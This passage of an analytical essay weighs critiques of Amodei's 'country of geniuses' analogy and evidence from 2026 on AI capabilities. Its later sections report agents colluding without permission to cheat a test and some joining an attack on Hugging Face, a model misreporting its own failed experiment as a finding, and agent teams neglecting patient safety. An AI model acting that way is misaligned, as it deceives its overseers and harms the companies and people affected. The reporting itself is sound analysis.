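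One reply is that a supplier can refuse some uses of its product without threatening the state. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Smith quotes at length, concedes that it sounds wrong for companies to impose policy on the military. But two administrations had agreed to Anthropic's terms, and a government that came to dislike them could cancel the contract and say why. Ball argues that if the government also punishes the company, every other firm will learn that it must do business on the government's terms or lose its business. In the Washington case, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, ABC News reported. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations.

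The strength of this reply depends on whether the government can buy elsewhere, which it could in 2026. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on the day of Hegseth's order, and by September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A company's refusal is hardly a veto if the government can get around it in a few months. Even so, the government was still working out how to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats while it defended the blacklisting in court (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). If only one company had a country of geniuses, there would be no substitute, and Thompson's argument would be much harder to answer. He admits that current models do not rival the US military,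 so his argument works better as a forecast of what states will do than as a justification for what the US government did in February.

Amodei also replies that state control creates its own danger. He fears that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". Thompson and Smith want elected officials in charge, but elections are only one restraint on those officials. They also need the cooperation of many other people, which AI might replace. Anthropic made a narrower version of this point in its statement on the dispute. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and powerful AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Allowing "any lawful use" would permit uses that the law has not yet been updated to restrict.

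Thompson shares the worry about surveillance and says that Congress should pass new laws, because relying on an unelected executive's conscience leads to something worse. That is surely right as a permanent arrangement, but it offers little protection until the laws pass, and Anthropic's refusal was meant for that period. He also favours openly available models because he thinks the best defence against AI is more AI. That is hard to reconcile with taking the nuclear comparison literally, since nobody proposes to protect the public from nuclear weapons by distributing them.

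### The case against national rivalry

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, quotes the official's verdict directly, which Thompson and Smith do not. The writer warns that Amodei profits when people believe his products are powerful, but supposes for the sake of argument that he may be right, and asks why he is then hurrying to build the technology. The writer blames capitalism, which rewards whoever builds it first, and nationalism, which turns the same race into a contest between states.

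The central objection is that Amodei ignores the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, another may think it is preparing to attack and arm in response, leaving both less safe. Amodei has called for an "entente" of democracies that develops powerful AI first and uses it to keep autocracies in check. Current Affairs cites the alliances of 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war by drawing in every member. An alliance meant to contain the danger of AI could likewise lead to a war in which both sides use it.

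The essay also argues that Amodei should sort countries by whether they are aggressive, not whether they are autocratic. Autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, and Amodei himself says that the Chinese would suffer most from AI-enabled repression. Other countries should care about aggression, and by that standard Current Affairs considers the United States a greater threat than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after 2001 and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president. It wants Washington to work with China and to strengthen the United Nations, which Amodei's essay never mentions.

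A state's record is useful evidence, but an adviser also has to consider what the state might do once nobody could stop it. A government that faces few limits at home may be harder to restrain abroad. This doesn't justify the "entente", though, because Chinese advisers would reason the same way about the United States, and a security dilemma can arise even when neither side wants war.

Thompson, who has no faith in international law, gives a more concrete example. Most of the world's advanced chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan, and while China depends on them, it has a strong reason not to attack the island. Export controls weaken that reason. If AI really is as important as nuclear weapons, China might do best to destroy the factories if it can't have AI, so that nobody else can either. This is a serious objection to the measure Amodei emphasizes most, and it doesn't depend on trusting Beijing.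 Mowshowitz supports the controls but doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" helps.

Amodei argued in January that authoritarian states would not stop. He said that the technology has enormous economic and military value, that there is no way to enforce an agreement, and that he did not see how anyone could persuade those states to give it up. He did call for an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, though he admitted that the political mood was against it. Current Affairs says that strong American support could make international law enforceable, but it does not explain how inspectors would catch a country that cheated.

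One LessWrong commenter argued that training a powerful model takes so many chips that monitors could watch chip factories and large datacenters, even if developers spread the work over several sites. Another thought developers could disguise distributed systems well enough that a slowdown begun now would last no more than five to ten years.

The first commenter also estimated how long a freeze on the size of training runs would delay progress, using figures from the research group Epoch. Computation for the largest runs had been growing by a factor of four to five a year, and better algorithms added the equivalent of another threefold gain. Together they multiplied effective computation by about 4.5 × 3, or 13.5, each year. With computation frozen, only the threefold gain would remain, and progress that would otherwise take five years would take 5 × ln 13.5 ÷ ln 3, or about twelve. The estimate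 assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, though a shortage of chips for experiments could slow that improvement and AI systems that do research could speed it up.

Seven extra years would help the imagined adviser a great deal, but only if China joined in. Amodei still wants to withhold the chips, so American negotiators would have to persuade Beijing that the controls are not meant to keep China behind permanently.

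## Doubts that AI will resemble such a country, and the evidence

The critics who want a pause, state control or a deal with China all assume that AI will resemble a country of geniuses. Others doubt that AI will be much like a country, or expect it to change the world far more slowly than the sudden arrival of such a country would.

### Institutions may set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will bring change slowly. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI will be unimportant. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Amodei's comparison of AI to a new nation is close to the view they reject, though their essay came out nine months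 before his passage.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the argument on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They call the opposing view technological determinism and attribute it to many AI chief executives. Their example, the prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, comes from Amodei's 2024 essay, not from the passage.

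Their main example is medicine. Even if AI discovers drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years, and someone has to work out whether they can be shortened without making them less safe. Amodei is closer to this position than the phrase "country of geniuses" suggests, since he warned in 2024 that his geniuses would have to wait for clinical trials. The two sides disagree about how much such delays would reduce the speedup from AI.

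The argument applies best to Amodei's fourth and fifth headings, unemployment and the shock of rapid change, because employers and ministries have to adopt a technology before it can disrupt them. It is weaker on the security threats, because a terrorist using AI doesn't need an institution's approval, and neither do AI agents that break into a company. It partly applies to a dictator, since replacing the police with machines would mean rebuilding a large bureaucracy. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI can also be slow to defend themselves, so the same slowness that delays AI's benefits may help an attacker.

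Kapoor and colleagues take the risks seriously. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. They accept that slowing change can provide more time, but they criticise people who rely mainly on slower capability gains for protection. Since September, Amodei's position has been close to the one they criticise.

### Powerful AI and "Boring AI"

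*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) responded to the essay itself on the day it appeared. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, approved of most of it, but he distinguishes powerful AI from "Boring AI", his term for AI that falls short of Amodei's definition. He thinks Amodei makes this distinction early but doesn't maintain it, so people who read only excerpts may conclude that ordinary AI deserves the same treatment, a concern that several of January's headlines confirmed.

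Frazier worries about bad laws. He already sees state and federal bills that treat AI as a single, unchanging technology, and he would reserve intervention for proven risks from the most advanced models. His view is compatible with the official's verdict, which is only about powerful AI, but it implies that the verdict doesn't justify rules for simpler systems such as customer-service chatbots.

Two categories are too few to describe the models of late 2026. None meets Amodei's definition of powerful AI, but Anthropic considered one too good at hacking to release to the public, which makes it hard to call that model boring. An adviser would do better to ask what each model can do than whether powerful AI has arrived.

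### Is the alarm self-serving?

Other critics have accused Amodei of exaggerating for gain, or of exaggerating full stop. They were all responding to things he said after January.

In *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner op-ed of 24 July 2026, the regulatory adviser Eric Miller quotes Amodei's June comparison of future AI to weaponizable nuclear materials. Miller argues that Anthropic can afford outside testing and complicated compliance rules but a ten-person start-up cannot, so the rules would protect Anthropic from competition, a result known as regulatory capture. Frazier, who is much friendlier to Amodei, also advised some scepticism because of Amodei's stake in the company.

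A motive for exaggerating is a reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Miller's argument is mostly about the remedies, and even there he overstates it, because Amodei's June proposal covered only the largest models. He makes a better point about export controls, which he says led China to spend billions on its own chip industry. That might be a reason to drop the controls, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the country of geniuses would be.

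Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made nearly the opposite complaint. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026), published by The Next Web, reports that in a letter of 5 October he asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to buy its shares while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. He was responding to Amodei's remarks on CNN and to Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. He also wanted Amodei to talk more about national security, which is the subject of the "country of geniuses" passage. If Amodei's warnings are a sales technique, a share offering is an odd time to use them. They could still help Anthropic with regulators while hurting it with investors, but neither possibility is evidence about whether 25% is too high.

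President Trump went further and said the fears were false. He responded in posts on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for companies to slow down. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that he called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a hoax and argued that restrictions would only help China. He gave no technical reason for doubting the danger. In another post, quoted in Mitchell's *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (2026), he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In saying so, he conceded much of Amodei's point, because a country of geniuses would be a formidable rival if AI decides which nation wins. Trump also wrote that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Being subject to such power does make an AI company different from a foreign country.

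### How able are the geniuses?

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha argues that the language people use about AI distorts their understanding of it and misdirects public concern. Sinha was writing about September's warnings and Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", but "country of geniuses" is the same kind of metaphor. Whether it misleads depends on what the systems can do, which researchers learned a lot about in 2026.

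Epoch AI ran the most direct test of the "geniuses" claim by giving models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

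A score of 65% is less impressive than it sounds. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes the October round, reports that the researchers would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a colleague had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. A new graduate might make that mistake, but Astra then reported the failures as a key finding about those models, which a Nobel Prize winner would hardly do.

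Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in a harder test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Narayanan was also on the team, so the study is not independent of the slow-change school. The team took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers as clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and started with sensible ideas, but they tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as discoveries. Both stopped with more than half the model budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models. But in Epoch's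 November round, newer models showed some of the same habits, reusing existing ideas and settling for their first attempts.

The same generation of models has done things that no Epoch employee could do. An OpenAI system proved a result on the Yang–Mills equations, which underlie modern particle physics. Proving it had been one of the most famous open problems in the field. Linford (2026) reported in November that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version, in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

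Kapoor and colleagues have the most plausible explanation for this contrast. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and tasks where somebody has to judge it. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts at the first kind, each reliably marked. No test comparable to checking a proof exists for whether a research question is good. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, ran into the same limit in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). Fable, a model he calls "almost" AGI, rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second childish, and Fable identified neither problem until he complained.

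For a security adviser, it matters whether a threat depends on work that is easy to check. Hacking mostly does, because a break-in either works or fails. Statecraft and grand strategy are hard to check, so Amodei's "virtual Bismarck" looks a good deal further off than an army of hackers. Weapons research is in between, since checking a design means building and testing it.

Progress has also been very quick. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Epoch found that models tend to prefer their own output to better human work, so 26% may be too high. The increase is harder to dismiss, because the same bias would presumably have raised February's number too.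 The best average score on Epoch's test rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch has already dropped one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try.

The doubters are right about AI's present abilities. No model in November 2026 was both better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work for weeks without supervision. Models still lack judgement, which a ruler or general would need most. The trend favours Amodei, though, and the one or two years he estimated in January have not yet passed.

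### Would the copies act as one country?

Fifty million AI geniuses would be much less of a threat if they could not act together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone had cooperated without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the July attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score the test they were taking.

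This is good evidence for Amodei that copies can organise themselves when nobody has asked them to, but weaker evidence for a nation with a will of its own. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes the attack as an offshoot of the agents' efforts to help one another cheat, so they were united by the test that OpenAI had set them all. They were also a minority, at most 6% of the total, since Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. But few human conspiracies have needed a majority, and 700 agents were enough to break into a real company.

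Teams of agents that are allowed to cooperate behave differently from a single agent, and often worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

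No agent could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The software had to judge 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, and the 95% safety goal required treating at least 27 of those 28. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the cheapest way to meet the safety goal cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100, or $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many imaginary deaths to accept to save money.

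With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong models and no more than five points for the two weakest.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that somebody else will deal with a problem. They used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of the original gap. Agents in teams had mostly done their assigned jobs and left the overall result to others.

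The pattern was less clear elsewhere. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. All the models were versions of Claude. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent in charge of safety that could change any agent's code.

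These results count against the idea that identical copies automatically share one will. If most agents stick to their own tasks, a takeover that depended on millions of them would need something to organise it, as the Hugging Face attack did. But real countries and companies also go wrong when responsibility is divided, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite research on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster as a human example. In this respect the copies resemble a country more than a single mind. The results shouldn't reassure an adviser either, because a model that behaves well when examiners test one copy may behave much worse in a team.

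The doubters have a slightly stronger case on whether copies of an AI would act together, because nobody has seen AI agents pursue a common political aim. But they have no grounds for assuming that the copies would get in one another's way.

### A country that arrives in stages, at home

The analogy is weakest in how the country appears. Amodei imagines it materialising all at once somewhere in the world, but real AI systems arrive one model at a time from identifiable companies that are subject to the law.

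The nearest thing to a sudden arrival in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic said that the model's hacking ability had improved sharply and decided against a general release. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them.

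A sudden jump equal to seven months of progress is large, but far smaller than a new superpower appearing overnight. The world also had a warning and some time to respond. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By November such releases had become routine. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reported that every paying customer could use Fable 5.2, while only vetted groups received its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2.

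A restricted release gives governments little time to prepare. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision. A government that learned of a dangerous ability when a company first restricted it might have half a year to prepare, or less if AI began to improve itself quickly. And in April, Anthropic itself chose to hold the model back, when a less careful company could have released it.

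The US government has more control over Anthropic than over a foreign power, because it can investigate the company, regulate it or refuse to buy from it. The country would also face physical limits. In *A Country of Geniuses*, a direct response to the essay, Nate Hagens (2026), who writes about energy and resources, calls a datacenter "a physical machine plugged into the Earth" and complains that Amodei has almost nothing to say about power, water or materials. He expects shortages and permits to slow the country's growth, and he doubts that an economy could physically grow by 10–20% a year. He doesn't put numbers on the limits, so it is hard to judge how soon they would matter. A datacenter that depends on one grid connection is unusually easy to cut off, which would help contain the AIs at least while they stay inside it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage elsewhere.

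AI companies also rent out their geniuses. Mowshowitz gives Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. Geniuses working for a great many customers are unlikely to all act together, and the company that owns them can cut off a customer who misbehaves. But renting them out makes Amodei's second danger more likely, because some of those customers will be criminals.

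The state is one of the customers. Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*, an essay about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, argues that people should worry less about autonomous robots and more about error-prone systems inside government departments. Its example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as targets. According to Israeli sources who spoke to +972 Magazine, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, although they knew that around 10% of the system's choices were mistakes. Lavender was far less capable than the AI Amodei describes, so the case is weak evidence about powerful AI. But it shows that an official can be part of the danger, which is easy to forget in Amodei's thought experiment because the official's role there is to assess the threat.

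The evidence on how suddenly AI would appear and where it would be strongly favours the doubters, but mainly for advisers in Washington. For an adviser in Brazil or Poland, the "country of geniuses" is abroad, because foreign companies own the systems and foreign laws govern them.
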